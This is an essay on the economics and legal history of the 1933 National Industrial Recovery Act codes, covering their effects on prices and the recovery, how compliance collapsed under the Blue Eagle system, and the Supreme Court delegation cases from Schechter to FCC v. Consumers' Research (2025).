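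Taylor's 1999 study also treated every month from June 1933 to May 1935 as a cartel month for the whole economy. But the pencil makers had no approved code for the first eight of those months, and by the last twelve many firms in other industries were ignoring theirs. Averaging over the whole period could easily hide a real effect in the autumn of 1933. The 2007 study avoided much of this problem by following each industry separately. The Census of Manufactures, the source of the macaroni figures, has a similar weakness because the government took it only every second year, which makes a collapse in the middle of the period hard to see.

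The codes also differed too much for an average to be very informative. A national figure combines industries whose codes limited capacity with others whose codes contained little more than a minimum wage and a ban on bribery. The finding of a small average effect is compatible with a large effect in industries that had strong rules and an established association to run them.

### Whether the codes slowed the recovery

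A separate and much more heated dispute concerns the codes' effect on the whole economy. Michael Weinstein, who published the first modern statistical study of the Act in 1980, estimated that the codes raised prices by about 14 per cent a year and reduced national output by 3 to 6 per cent a year. He thought the economy could not have recovered normally while the wage and price rules were in effect.

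Cole and Ohanian made the best-known version of this case, starting from the weakness of the recovery. Output per adult was 39 per cent below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27 per cent below it in 1939, even though the banks had stabilised, the money supply had grown and productivity was back on trend. Real wages in manufacturing were well above trend, although in an ordinary market high unemployment should have pushed them down.

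To explain this, Cole and Ohanian built a model in which firms in some industries may collude only if they pay their workers more. Workers who already have jobs bargain for high wages, so firms hire fewer people. They compared this model with a competitive one and concluded that New Deal policies accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between actual output and its trend.

That figure covers more than the codes, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on them. The model runs from 1934 to 1939, and the codes ended in May 1935. For the later years, the paper relies on the National Labor Relations Act and the government's reluctance to enforce antitrust law. It reports, for instance, that Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, received identical bids from steel firms on 257 occasions between June 1935 and May 1936.

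Papadimitriou and Hannsgen object to the model's assumption that markets would have been perfectly competitive without the New Deal. In 1927, U.S. Steel alone made more than half of the country's steel rails, and trade associations had spent the 1920s weakening competition with government help. The steel code offers some support for this objection. Cole and Ohanian say the industry adopted basing-point pricing under the Act, but in 1933 the steelmakers told the NRA that their scheme did not substantially change their existing practice. If the steelmakers were right, the code contributed less to the identical bids of 1935 than Cole and Ohanian suppose.

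Papadimitriou and Hannsgen also object that the unemployed people in the model could easily get worse jobs but are holding out for better-paid ones, which is hard to reconcile with accounts from the 1930s. They accept that vigorous antitrust enforcement is good for consumers. They argue that the codes did little damage, and do not claim that cartels were a good idea.

George Bittlingmayer partly defended the idea. Firms with heavy fixed costs, such as a large factory they must pay for whether or not it is busy, can ruin one another by cutting prices to the cost of producing each extra unit. A cartel may let them cover their fixed costs and stay open. He examined quarterly figures for 1930 to 1939 and found that the Act had no significant effect on output, which he took as evidence against the textbook view. Taylor pointed out in 1999 that widespread disobedience of the codes would produce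 the same result.

Gauti Eggertsson went further and argued that the codes helped. By 1933 prices had been falling for years and short-term interest rates were close to zero. If people expect prices to fall by 5 per cent a year, a loan at zero interest costs them 5 per cent a year in real terms, because they repay it in dollars that buy more. If they expect prices to rise by 3 per cent, they repay less in real terms than they borrowed, so it makes sense to borrow and spend now. Policies that pushed up prices and wages could therefore encourage spending, even if they would do harm in normal times.

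Christopher Hanes tested this account against the timing of wage increases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes his results in a history of the New Deal. Wages rose sharply between November 1936 and October 1937, when people should have expected prices to rise less because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were trying to hold inflation down. Hanes found that the codes and the growth of unions explained the period's unusual wage increases better than expectations of inflation did. This weakens one part of Eggertsson's case, but it does not show that higher expected prices had no effect on spending.

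The two camps also judge the same recovery by different standards. Neumann and Taylor note in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal* that Eggertsson stresses how fast output grew, by 39 per cent between 1933 and 1937, while Cole and Ohanian stress how far it remained below its potential. Both descriptions are accurate, because an economy that has lost more than a third of its output can grow very quickly and still be well below its potential.

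### Higher wages or higher prices

Much of this argument is about the Act as a whole, but collusion and compulsory wage increases can reduce employment in different ways. A cartel sells less at a higher price and so needs fewer workers. A minimum wage makes each hour of work more expensive, whether or not firms collude. An employer with $1,000 a week for wages can buy 4,000 hours of labour at 25 cents an hour but only 2,500 at 40 cents. The 1933 Act encouraged collusion and raised wages at the same time, so it is hard to attribute lost employment to either one.

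Researchers can partly separate the effects of the wage rules from those of collusion by comparing months under the wage rules alone with months in which firms could also collude. From August 1933 the government asked individual firms to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement, a temporary pledge to pay at least about 40 cents an hour and shorten the working week until their industry had its own code. The agreement did not set up cartels. Some industries moved on to a full code almost at once, as steel did on 19 August, but machine tool makers waited until March 1934.

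Neumann and Taylor used this difference to study 11 industries. They looked for sudden changes in employment, hours, wages, prices and output that earlier trends could not explain, and found that some coincided with policy changes. They concluded that the 1933 Act slowed a recovery that had already begun. By estimates they cite, unemployment fell by five percentage points between March and July 1933, before most of the rules took effect. It then fell by only about three points in nearly two years, from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent. After the codes ended, it fell to 12.3 per cent by May 1937.

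Unemployment would have fallen to some extent after May 1935 in any case, because a lot of money was coming into the country from Europe and government policy encouraged spending. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence against the codes than it looks.

The Cato Institute reports Taylor's estimate that the temporary agreement would by itself have created about 1.34 million jobs, but only by sharing out the work, since total hours fell by more than 9 per cent. By the same estimates, the industry codes that replaced it would have destroyed almost as many jobs. The Cato Institute attributes most of the damage to the wage increases and less to monopoly prices. The estimates do not quite prove that, because the codes kept the wage rules and added collusion, but they suggest that the worst effects came after firms gained the power to collude.

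In December 1933, when the policy was still new, John Maynard Keynes criticised both halves of it in an open letter to Roosevelt. He argued that rising prices are welcome when they result from people spending more, but of "vastly inferior value" when they result from the government increasing costs or restricting output. He approved in principle of the attempt to distribute income more equally, but he wanted the government to borrow and spend.

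### Small firms and the Darrow board

By early 1934 small businesses were complaining that the codes favoured their larger competitors. Johnson and Senator Gerald Nye planned a board to hear their complaints, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *National Recovery Review Board*. Roosevelt set it up in March, with the defence lawyer Clarence Darrow as chairman. Roosevelt's order, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, required the six members to report whether any code promoted monopoly or oppressed small enterprises, and which provisions did so.

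The board's report in May was far harsher than the administration can have wanted. Time wrote that guards stood outside the locked printing room for 18 hours while staff copied it. A news agency dispatch, *Scathing Report* in the newspaper archive Papers Past, put its length at more than 80,000 words. The board called the NRA a complete failure that fostered monopoly and oppressed small firms. Most of the report dealt with the steel and motion picture codes. *NRA From Within* (Thompson and Van Kleeck, 1934) says the board also found oppression of small firms under the codes for soft coal, electrical manufacturing and ice. The pamphlet is openly partisan, and William Thompson had resigned from the board, warning of a trend towards fascism.

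Another dispatch in Papers Past reported that the board recommended collective ownership of industry as the only cure. This went far beyond complaints about particular clauses, and a reader could accept the complaints without accepting the recommendation. One member, the financial columnist John Sinclair, published a dissent alongside the report.

Johnson attached a sharp rebuttal. The NRA had already stated its position in the findings that accompanied each code. Simpson had found that the steel code would not oppress small enterprises or discriminate against them, and that critics of its pricing rules had failed to prove their objections. Johnson made the same finding about the pencil code, and could support it with rules that favoured small firms. One let the smallest pencil makers open new accounts with orders of $50, while the largest had to require $100.

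Neither side had strong evidence. The board relied on hearings, which firms with a grievance had much more reason to attend than other firms. But the NRA's findings were predictions made before the codes had operated. The board had the stronger argument on steel, because the voting rules alone left small producers with almost no influence over the code they had to obey. Darrow was still pressing his case a year later, when he testified at the Senate Committee on Finance's *Investigation of National Recovery Administration* (1935).

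Taylor's 1999 study roughly tested who gained by comparing monthly business failures among manufacturers with debts above and below $100,000. While the Act was in force, failures among the larger firms were about 29 per cent lower than would be expected from other conditions. Among the smaller firms, they were about 6 per cent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The codes therefore do not seem to have increased failures among small manufacturers, though some of them had feared this. But the Act's supporters had promised to end ruinous competition for all firms, and only the larger ones clearly benefited.

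## How compliance with the codes collapsed in 1934

Most firms seemed to be obeying the codes in the autumn of 1933, but by the following spring many were openly breaking them. Although the legal penalties had not changed, firms had learned how rarely the government applied them.

### The blanket code of summer 1933

By late July 1933 the NRA had approved codes for only three industries, covering about 550,000 workers. It could not impose a compulsory code without a public hearing, and hearings were slow. The administration therefore used section 4(a) of the Act, which let the President make voluntary agreements with individual businesses. The President's Reemployment Agreement, known as the "blanket code", took effect on 1 August.

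*Deconstructing the Monolith* (Taylor 2019), a history of the 1933 Act, describes the terms of the agreement that employers signed. Factory workers would earn at least 40 cents an hour and work no more than 35 hours a week. Clerks and shop assistants could work up to 40 hours, for at least $14 or $15 a week outside the smallest towns. Employers also promised to limit the employment of children under 16 and to buy from other firms that had signed.

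In return, a firm could display the Blue Eagle and its slogan, "We Do Our Part". Post offices handed out the posters and put up an "honor roll" of local signers, while volunteers went door to door asking households to shop only where they saw the emblem. Roosevelt compared it to the bright badge soldiers wear in a night attack so that their comrades do not fire on them, which implied that shopkeepers without one risked being treated as enemies.

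The agreement was voluntary in law but hard to refuse. Hugh Johnson said that losing the emblem would be "a sentence of economic death". *Buy Now! Buy Here!*, Taylor's earlier article on the emblem, reports that even shopkeepers with no employees wanted the emblem because they feared a boycott, though the Act did not cover them. By mid-September the NRA estimated that 85 per cent of employers had signed the agreement or were covered by a code.

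Some employers who signed the agreement did not have to keep to a 35- or 40-hour week. By mid-October the government had approved 350 exceptions, and grocers and pharmacies could have staff work 48 hours a week. Some grocers shortened their opening hours to avoid hiring anyone. The agreement was supposed to lapse at the end of 1933, but the codes came so slowly that Roosevelt extended it, eventually for as long as the Act lasted.

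### The route from a complaint to a court

A firm that broke a code risked a fine of up to $500 a day and the loss of its Blue Eagle emblem. The NRA could not impose the fine itself and had to persuade the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission to take the firm to court. It could remove the emblem on its own authority, and Johnson thought this "more severe than any puny fine".

The NRA removed no emblems in the first ten weeks. It had no procedure for doing so until October 1933, when it created a Compliance Division with 54 state and branch offices and about 1,400 staff. The first firm to lose its emblem was a restaurant in Gary, Indiana. All forty employees had complained, and one was earning 14 cents an hour. The case made national news, and the owner promised to fix the problems immediately.

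Complaints about wages and hours went to the local NRA office. Complaints about prices and other trade practices went first to the industry's code authority. The NRA office would write to the firm, invite the owner in to explain, and send a field adjuster if that failed. If the owner paid any back wages and signed a promise to comply, the office closed the case. Otherwise it could send the file to Washington, where officials could hold a hearing and take away the firm's NRA emblem. The NRA's litigation division then decided whether to refer the case to government prosecutors. Some complainants called the NRA the "National Run Around" because they were sent back and forth between offices.

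Taylor and Klein give the totals up to the end of the system in May 1935:

| Stage | Complaints | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Processed by state and branch offices | 155,102 | 100% |
| Sent to the national office in Washington | 7,136 | 4.6% |
| Sent to the litigation division | 2,064 | 1.3% |
| Reached a court | 564 | 0.4% |

More than half of the complaints, 88,872, were valid but went no further than advice and threats from a state office. Taylor finds that when the offices confirmed a violation, they brought the firm back into compliance about two-thirds of the time. Visits worked much better than letters. But a firm that settled after underpaying its staff usually had to pay only the wages it owed, so it lost almost nothing by cheating until somebody complained.

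Workers had good reason to fear reporting violations. Samuel Hoffman of the Bronx, who had a family of eight to feed, wrote to Johnson that no employer in New York would hire him after he reported his employer. In May 1934 Roosevelt banned employers from dismissing workers who reported violations. Soon afterwards a Louisiana employer threatened to make his whole shop suffer unless the person who had complained came forward, and dismissed the man who did. The man's case passed between NRA offices and a district attorney for more than seven months, and he never got his job back.

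Small firms objected instead that the code authority handling trade-practice complaints could include their competitors. Supreme Instruments, a Mississippi firm with 150 employees, refused to file its prices because an officer of the code authority was its main rival. It also paid less than the code's minimum wage, and 61 of its workers asked the NRA to let it continue, apparently because they feared for their jobs. The NRA removed the firm's Blue Eagle in December 1934. A few months later, the NRA's lawyers decided that the firm had probably been right that a more lenient code applied to it.

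Enforcement did not always serve the public either. Pete Theodor, a baker in Washington, D.C., lost his Blue Eagle for selling bread at five cents a loaf when the industry had agreed on six. The NRA had sent undercover buyers to catch him. The most common trade-practice complaint was that a firm had not filed its prices, a violation many customers would not have minded.

Only 316 of about 121,000 labour complaints concerned child labour, which Taylor takes as a sign that most firms obeyed the ban. The low number somewhat supports Roosevelt's early claim to have ended child labour in the cotton mills, though families that needed a child's wages had little reason to report the employer.

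### When it pays to obey

Taylor and Klein express a firm's decision as a single condition. The firm obeys its code as long as

θ1·BE + θ2·F ≥ (πd − π*) + γ

The left side is what the firm expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ1 | The chance, in the firm's own estimation, that cheating will cost it the Blue Eagle |
| BE | The business it thinks it would lose without the emblem |
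| θ2 | The chance, again in its own estimation, of a fine or prison |
| F | The cost to the firm of that fine or prison term |
| πd | Its profit if it cheats while its rivals obey |
| π* | Its profit if every firm obeys, before the cost of complying |
| γ | The cost of complying, mainly higher wages, which a cheat avoids |

Suppose a firm that cheats would make $250 in extra profit by undercutting its rivals and save $150 in wages, for a total gain of $400. Losing the emblem would cost it $2,000 in sales, and the fine is $500.

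| | At first | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of losing the emblem | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss of business | $400 | $100 |
| Believed chance of a fine | 10% | 1% |
| Expected fine | $50 | $5 |
| Total expected loss | $450 | $105 |
| Decision | Obey | Cheat |

The penalties are the same in both columns, and only the firm's beliefs about them have changed. Most of the deterrent comes from the emblem, so the firm has more to fear from losing customers than from being prosecuted. If shoppers lose interest and the emblem is worth only $1,000 to the firm, its expected loss at the original odds falls to $250. The firm then cheats, even though it thinks it is as likely to be caught as before.

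Cheating spreads as firms see it go unpunished. The firms that think punishment least likely cheat first. When nothing happens to them, other firms decide that punishment is less likely than they had thought, and some of those firms cheat too. Shoppers also learn that a firm with a Blue Eagle in its window may be breaking the rules, so they stop looking for the emblem, and firms have less to fear from losing it.

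Under the codes, a firm that lowered its own prices to retaliate against a price-cutter also committed a violation and risked losing its emblem. Firms therefore depended more on the government to punish cheats than members of a private cartel would have.

### How firms found out

In Lincoln, Nebraska, enthusiasm faded within months. By September 1933, 94 per cent of the city's 2,015 employers had signed the blanket code. On 2 December the whole local compliance board resigned, complaining that it had sent several cases to Washington and "there has been nothing done". The board estimated that only 30 per cent of the city's firms were obeying the rules, though almost all still displayed the Blue Eagle. Ten days later the board in Lowell, Massachusetts, also resigned. Both resignations made national news, so firms elsewhere could learn how little Washington was doing to enforce the code.

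Honest employers came under pressure from rivals who cheated. Charles Mynatt, a grocer in Knoxville, Tennessee, returned his Blue Eagle emblem in October because he could not match competitors who ignored the code unless he also cut wages. Two NRA officials asked him to display a "provisional" Blue Eagle anyway. He agreed out of patriotism and went on paying less than the code required. Shoppers could probably have learned little from an emblem that officials were giving to firms they knew were violating the code.

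Compliance also collapsed in the lumber industry, but more slowly. David Mason, the executive officer of its code authority, said that most firms obeyed the code for many months because they feared the consequences of disobeying. The first violators became "more brazen and outspoken" when the government failed to act against them, and they encouraged their neighbours to join them. By June 1934 the code had almost no effect.

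Taylor's account of William Belcher, who owned nine small sawmills in Alabama, shows why Mason's members lost their fear. The code authority reported Belcher in September 1933, and the NRA removed his Blue Eagle in December. The press reported that he was paying 15 cents an hour. Belcher said he could not stay in business on the code's wages or sell lumber at its prices. Two weeks later the NRA's chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, asked the Department of Justice to postpone the case because he feared losing in court. A grand jury indicted Belcher the following April, but a judge upheld his objection to the charges, and the case had gone no further in that court by May 1935.

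The macaroni makers' code authority had no more success with its pleas for prosecutions. Its head, G. G. Hoskins, spent 1934 accusing large firms of breaking the price rules, but NRA departments disagreed on whether those rules were legal. In January 1935 he wrote that members generally no longer believed the authority's assurances about enforcement. Under the 1933 Act, an industry could write its own rules but needed the government to punish firms that broke them.

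### A few prosecutions for show

The NRA tried to persuade firms that punishment was more common than it was. On 28 February 1934 Cornelia Bryce Pinchot, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor, said that Blue Eagles were "adorning sweat shops" in hundreds of the state's towns. The next day the NRA called for 12 large firms to lose the emblem and referred 11 of the cases for legal action. The move made headlines, as the NRA had intended, but such punishment was far from typical.

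Smith set out the approach that April in a staff memo that he called "Machiavellian". He proposed using "threats" and "tricks" against locally well-known "chiselers", the usual word for firms that cheated on the codes. The NRA's lawyers were to choose flagrant cases, bring them before sympathetic judges where possible, and publicise them widely. By June they had filed 201 cases in 35 states. According to Taylor and Klein, so many firms had by then seen so many violations go unpunished that a handful of cases could not change their minds.

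The NRA also redesigned the emblem as a "Code Eagle", which from May 1934 carried the name of the firm's industry and a registration number. About three million firms were eligible to display it, but only 1,856,000 received one.

### The evidence from newspaper advertisements

Taylor and Klein measured how much firms valued the Blue Eagle by how often firms chose to include it in their advertisements. They examined the first 25 advertisements in each of eight daily newspapers every Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935. At the peak, in September and October 1933, as many as 44 per cent displayed the emblem. The share fell to about 22 per cent by January 1934 and dropped sharply again soon after Clarence Darrow's board published its criticism of the codes. During the last five months of the system it was about 5 per cent.

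Taylor and Klein followed seven companies that advertised in the *Christian Science Monitor* and stopped using the emblem. Five of them kept running the same advertisement but removed the emblem, so the fall in its use was not simply due to a change in which firms advertised.

Complaints about trade practices rose as the emblem disappeared. The correlation between the two was −0.608, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Output fell faster and real wages rose faster in months when more advertisements carried the emblem, as one would expect if it helped make firms comply with the codes.

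Taylor and Klein warn that the cause may run the other way, with firms dropping the emblem because the codes were already collapsing. The increase in complaints is also an imperfect measure of cheating, because the number of codes in force rose from 195 at the end of 1933 to about 400 four months later, giving firms many more rules to break. The correlation is suggestive, but its exact size deserves little weight because one series mostly falls while the other mostly rises.

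The timing is better evidence that firms' beliefs about punishment mattered. Respect for the emblem was already high in September 1933, before the NRA had removed any. It then fell while the NRA removed an average of about five emblems a day, for a total of 2,914 by May 1935. If firms had been responding to actual punishment, compliance should have improved. Taylor and Klein conclude that firms had greatly overestimated the risk of punishment and gradually corrected their mistake.

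The Blue Eagle emblem became less valuable to firms. In March 1934 the NRA's San Francisco office reported that a dry cleaner had lost his Blue Eagle, cut his price for cleaning and pressing a suit to 29 cents, and seen his business grow "tremendously". In May, NRA officials in Washington asked the Chicago office whether the public preferred firms with the emblem, and the office answered that it did not.

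"Collapse" is also too strong a word for what happened to compliance with some of the rules. In his 2019 book, Taylor found that the emblem's popularity was clearly related to complaints about trade practices but not significantly related to complaints about wages and hours. Labour complaints rose steeply in the spring of 1934, from about 3,000 in the two weeks before 3 March to 5,400 in the first two weeks of April. But average hourly pay in manufacturing rose from 56 to 58 cents that April, and the average working week shortened slightly.

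Taylor also compared months under a code before April 1934 with those afterwards. Prices rose about twice as fast in the earlier period, and wages about three times as fast, but both were still rising in the later one. Output fell by nearly the same amount in both periods. Many firms evidently kept obeying at least some of the rules after the crisis.

### Henry Ford's refusal to sign

The best-known test of the Blue Eagle came in August 1933, when Roosevelt approved the car industry's code and Henry Ford refused to sign it. Ford objected to the workers' right to bargain collectively, and he did not want to open his books to a trade association of rival carmakers, to which he did not belong. As Time's *Rugged Individualism v. Robust Collectivism* pointed out, the code bound him whether or not he signed. He could be fined for breaking it, but without a signed certificate of compliance he could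 not have the Blue Eagle emblem.

Ford maintained that he already treated his workers better than the code required, and said the company would have to "live down to it" to comply. Ford's minimum wage was higher, at 50 cents an hour compared with 43 cents under the code. But *The Ford Motor Company and the N.R.A* (Fine, 1958) reports that in September 1933 factory workers at the Rouge, Ford's main plant, earned an average of 59.5 cents an hour, while the industry average was 65.6 cents.

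Johnson at first left the matter to the public. *National Recovery*, a newspaper report of September 1933, quoted him as saying that the government would act only if Ford broke the code. Editorials attacked Ford, Chevrolet and Chrysler advertised their own compliance, and Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine stopped buying Ford's vehicles. Johnson later promised, according to Time's *Ford Is Out*, to go to the Attorney General as soon as he had "a clear-cut violation", but no case against Ford reached court.

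The boycott seems to have had little or no effect on ordinary sales. Ford kept its share of the American car market while the codes were in force, according to the historian Roger Biles, whom Taylor cites. Taylor suggests that customers did not punish Ford because they knew from the newspapers that it met the code's wage and hour rules, so they did not need the emblem to judge it as they would an unfamiliar shop. That is plausible, but the sales figures would look the same if car buyers had never cared about the Blue Eagle.

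Government orders mattered more. Federal agencies could not consider Ford's bids at first. A ruling in November 1933 allowed them to, but Roosevelt ended this in March 1934 by requiring every bidder to sign a certificate of compliance. By the summer Ford dealers were losing valuable government business. A news cable, *Ford and the N.R.A*, reported that Ford seemed ready to give in, but the letter Johnson had received was unsigned, and Ford never signed one.

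He did not need to, because a dealer could bid in his place. Fine reports in a footnote that a Ford employee who prepared most of the bids later stated that the Northwest Motor Company had sold the federal government 828 vehicles in 1933, 1,518 in 1934 and 3,833 in 1935. These figures show that the government bought more Fords through a dealer each year while officially refusing to deal with the company. Ford's total federal business may not have grown, because some of these sales probably replaced orders that the company would otherwise have won directly.

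### Inspecting every firm

In August 1934 the NRA sent four field adjusters to Mansfield, Ohio, where they visited all 483 firms in ten days rather than waiting for complaints, as the agency usually did. They found that the NRA was "a dead issue" there. Many employers had never seen their code, and fewer than a third kept records of wages and hours. Most said they would gladly comply if their competitors had to as well.

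The adjusters settled violations on the spot and took the Blue Eagle away from a hotel that refused to cooperate, which seems to have impressed other businesses. Ohio's compliance director, judging his own campaign, claimed that compliance had improved by at least 90 per cent. The evidence is firmer from Youngstown, where the NRA ran a similar drive. It collected $962 in back wages there in 1934 before the drive, and $13,648 in the first five months of 1935.

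In the spring of 1935 the NRA set out to inspect every boot and shoe factory in the country. It found violations at 44 per cent of the 491 plants it visited in New England, but at only three of the 34 in Ohio. Taylor found that between March and May the average working week fell by 7.2 per cent in boot and shoe factories and by 2.1 per cent in manufacturing as a whole, while hourly pay changed similarly in both. The inspections therefore probably reduced overtime, though they had little visible effect on wages. Officials in the Compliance Division wanted to make such inspections their normal method, but the Supreme Court struck down the codes on 27 May 1935.

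## The live poultry code and the constitutional limits on industry-written law

The case that ended the New Deal codes involved four members of the Schechter family, who ran two wholesale poultry businesses in Brooklyn. A jury had convicted them of breaking the code for New York's live poultry trade. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. It held that Congress had given away its lawmaking power and had tried to regulate local business that the Constitution left to the states. The Court abandoned the second holding within a few years, but the first still limits how far American legislatures can rely on rules that firms write.

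### The New York poultry trade and its code

New York was the country's largest market for live poultry, and 96 per cent of the birds sold there came from other states. Commission men received the shipments and sold them to slaughterhouse operators such as the Schechters, who sold to butchers and retail dealers, usually within a day (*A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, 1935). Much of the trade was kosher, so the retailer chose a live bird and the slaughterhouse then killed it. Stanley Reed, who argued the government's case, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the trade had shrunk from $57 million in 1927 to $27 million in 1933.

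Three trade associations sponsored the code and said they represented about 90 per cent of the industry. Roosevelt approved it on 13 April 1934. It set a basic 40-hour week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, barred workers under 16 and fixed how many people a slaughterhouse had to employ for a given volume of sales. Some of its trade rules, such as the bans on selling unfit birds and on overfeeding birds to add weight, protected buyers. Others protected sellers, for instance by treating a price below the market price as evidence of "destructive" price cutting.

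Under the "straight killing" rule, a retailer could choose a coop or half a coop but could not pick out particular birds. The government argued that when the first customers took the best birds, the price of the rest fell, which lowered prices across the whole market. Joseph Heller, for the Schechters, said that a customer who wanted three five-pound chickens had to accept the first three that came to hand. Justice Sutherland asked what would happen if all the chickens had gone to one end of the coop, according to the transcript of the argument in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*.

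Straight killing may have kept prices steadier, but it did so by stopping slaughterhouses from competing on choice. The ban on unfit birds had a much better justification. Shoppers generally could not tell a sick bird from a healthy one before it was dressed, so they had come to distrust the whole market. The government estimated that keeping unfit birds out would raise consumption by about 20 per cent. However, the code partly repeated New York City's existing inspection rules.

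### Nineteen convictions and one bad chicken

The indictment had 60 counts. The trial court dismissed 27, and the jury acquitted the defendants on 14. The other 19 produced convictions:

| Charge | Convictions | Result in the appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Letting customers choose individual birds | 10 | Upheld |
| Breaking the wage and hour rules | 2 | Reversed |
| Selling uninspected birds | 2 | Upheld |
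| False or missing reports of prices and sales | 2 | Upheld |
| Selling an unfit chicken | 1 | Upheld |
| Selling to unlicensed dealers | 1 | Upheld |
| Conspiracy | 1 | Upheld |

By Heller's account, an agent of the code authority marked three chickens at the slaughterhouse and followed them to the buyer. An autopsy found that one was egg-bound, meaning it could not expel an egg. Heller said a federal inspector had already approved that bird as fit. He put the total penalty at $7,000 in fines and three months in jail.

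Reed conceded that the Schechters had not agreed to the code, though he said that some of them had been present at stages of its preparation. The Schechters' lawyers listed 17 cases in which federal trial courts had ruled against the 1933 Act or the way officials had applied it. One was the prosecution of William Belcher, the Alabama sawmill owner, whose case the government had taken to the Supreme Court and then dropped. The government therefore defended the whole code system in a case that was mostly about whether butchers could choose which chickens they bought.

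### Why the codes were an unlawful delegation

In the Court's opinion, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected the argument that the Depression justified the codes, because an emergency does not enlarge constitutional powers. He also rejected the defense that the codes were voluntary cooperation, because they were criminal law, "binding equally those who assent and those who do not assent".

The Constitution gives federal lawmaking power to Congress. Congress may let officials fill in details or establish facts, but it must set the policy and the standard itself. The Court did not strike down a law for breaking this rule until January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. That case concerned another section of the 1933 Act, which let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits without telling him when to do so or requiring him to find any facts. That power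 at least had a definite subject. Hughes thought the codes raised a more basic problem, because the Act never defined the "fair competition" they were supposed to secure.

The government replied that Congress had long allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that was hardly more exact. Hughes answered that the commission brought a formal complaint, gave notice, held a hearing and had to support its findings with evidence, which a court could review. The phrase therefore acquired its meaning through individual cases, in which the accused could contest that meaning. Heller added that a firm faced no penalty until a court had ordered it to stop.

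The code system had no comparable procedure. Heller said that because the straight killing rule was already law, the trial judge had not let the Schechters argue that it was unreasonable. The codes could also go well beyond unfair conduct to include almost anything that might help an industry recover.

Hughes thought the findings the Act required from the President hardly narrowed this power. Whether an association was "truly representative" concerned who had written a code, not what it could contain. The ban on promoting monopoly left most business regulation open, and a finding that a code would advance the Act's purposes was just an opinion. He concluded that the President's discretion was "virtually unfettered".

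The government also repeated the argument that firms know their own industry best. It pointed out that Congress had used industry knowledge to set the standard height of drawbars, the bars that couple railway wagons. Hughes did not question that kind of technical help, but he said letting trade associations make whatever laws they thought wise was "unknown to our law".

Benjamin Cardozo, who had dissented alone in the oil case, agreed with the result this time. In a separate opinion, which Harlan Stone joined, he called the codes "delegation running riot". But he would have allowed the President to ban practices that were generally considered oppressive or unfair, even on a trade association's advice, because the President's approval would make the rule law. The straight killing rule failed this test because it banned an established practice that was neither unethical nor oppressive. On Cardozo's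 view, Congress could have let industry draft the codes if it had limited their purpose.

### The ground that did not last

The Court also held that the code exceeded Congress's power over commerce between the states. Hughes reasoned that interstate commerce in the chickens had ended when they reached Brooklyn, where the Schechters sold them only to local buyers. Low wages in a slaughterhouse might affect prices elsewhere, but only indirectly. If indirect effects were enough, he wrote, Congress could also control a local firm's rent and advertising.

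The Court began to abandon this narrow view in 1937. In *United States v. Darby* (1941) it upheld the Fair Labor Standards Act, which had made many of the codes' labour gains permanent. The distinction between direct and indirect effects would therefore do little to help an AI developer today, especially one that sells the same model in every state.

The rule against delegation survived, but courts have seldom used it to strike down a federal law. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has done so only twice, both times in 1935. That count leaves out a 1936 coal case about power given directly to private firms.

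### How coal producers kept their role

Congress passed a separate law for the coal industry in August 1935. It taxed coal sales at 15 per cent but refunded nine-tenths of the tax to producers that accepted a code. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, the other producers under the code had to follow the agreement. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district.

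The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private people power over firms whose interests often conflicted with theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) explains that the Court also treated this as a denial of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. The poultry code had at least needed the President's approval, whereas the coal producers could bind their competitors without any official deciding that the terms were in the public interest.

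In 1937 Congress passed a new coal law that kept the industry's boards but had them propose minimum prices to a public commission, which could approve, reject or change those prices. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court called this arrangement "unquestionably valid" because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

The new law was at least as harsh on producers that stayed out, which had to pay a tax of 19.5 per cent. It was not obviously better for coal buyers, since sellers still proposed the minimum prices. The Court accepted the law because a public body now had to decide whether those proposals became law. The constitutional test thus protects firms from being governed by their competitors, but it does not ensure that the rules are good for the public.

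### The Supreme Court's ruling of 2025

The Supreme Court returned to these cases in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Telecommunications carriers pay a percentage of their revenue into it. A private non-profit company forecasts the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' revenue estimates, and the FCC uses these figures to set the percentage each quarter. It was 25.2 per cent in the quarter in dispute.

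Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC, which had then handed it to the private company. The Court rejected both claims by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress had given the FCC an "intelligible principle", the modern term for an adequate standard. The company's role was lawful because it only gave advice and could not make policy. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could change its forecasts.

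The challengers objected that the FCC approved the forecasts almost automatically. Kagan answered that the forecasts could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She also doubted that a low rejection rate proved neglect, since the company might discuss its figures with officials before submitting them, or its task might be so narrow that there was little to dispute.

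That is reasonable for accounting forecasts, which officials can check against fixed rules, but less reassuring for technical rules that officials may not understand. The NRA also had the final say over the codes, but its staff could not review every clause. Under Kagan's test, hasty approval would not by itself make a code private lawmaking. A challenger would have to show that Congress had given the agency too little guidance, as it did in 1933.

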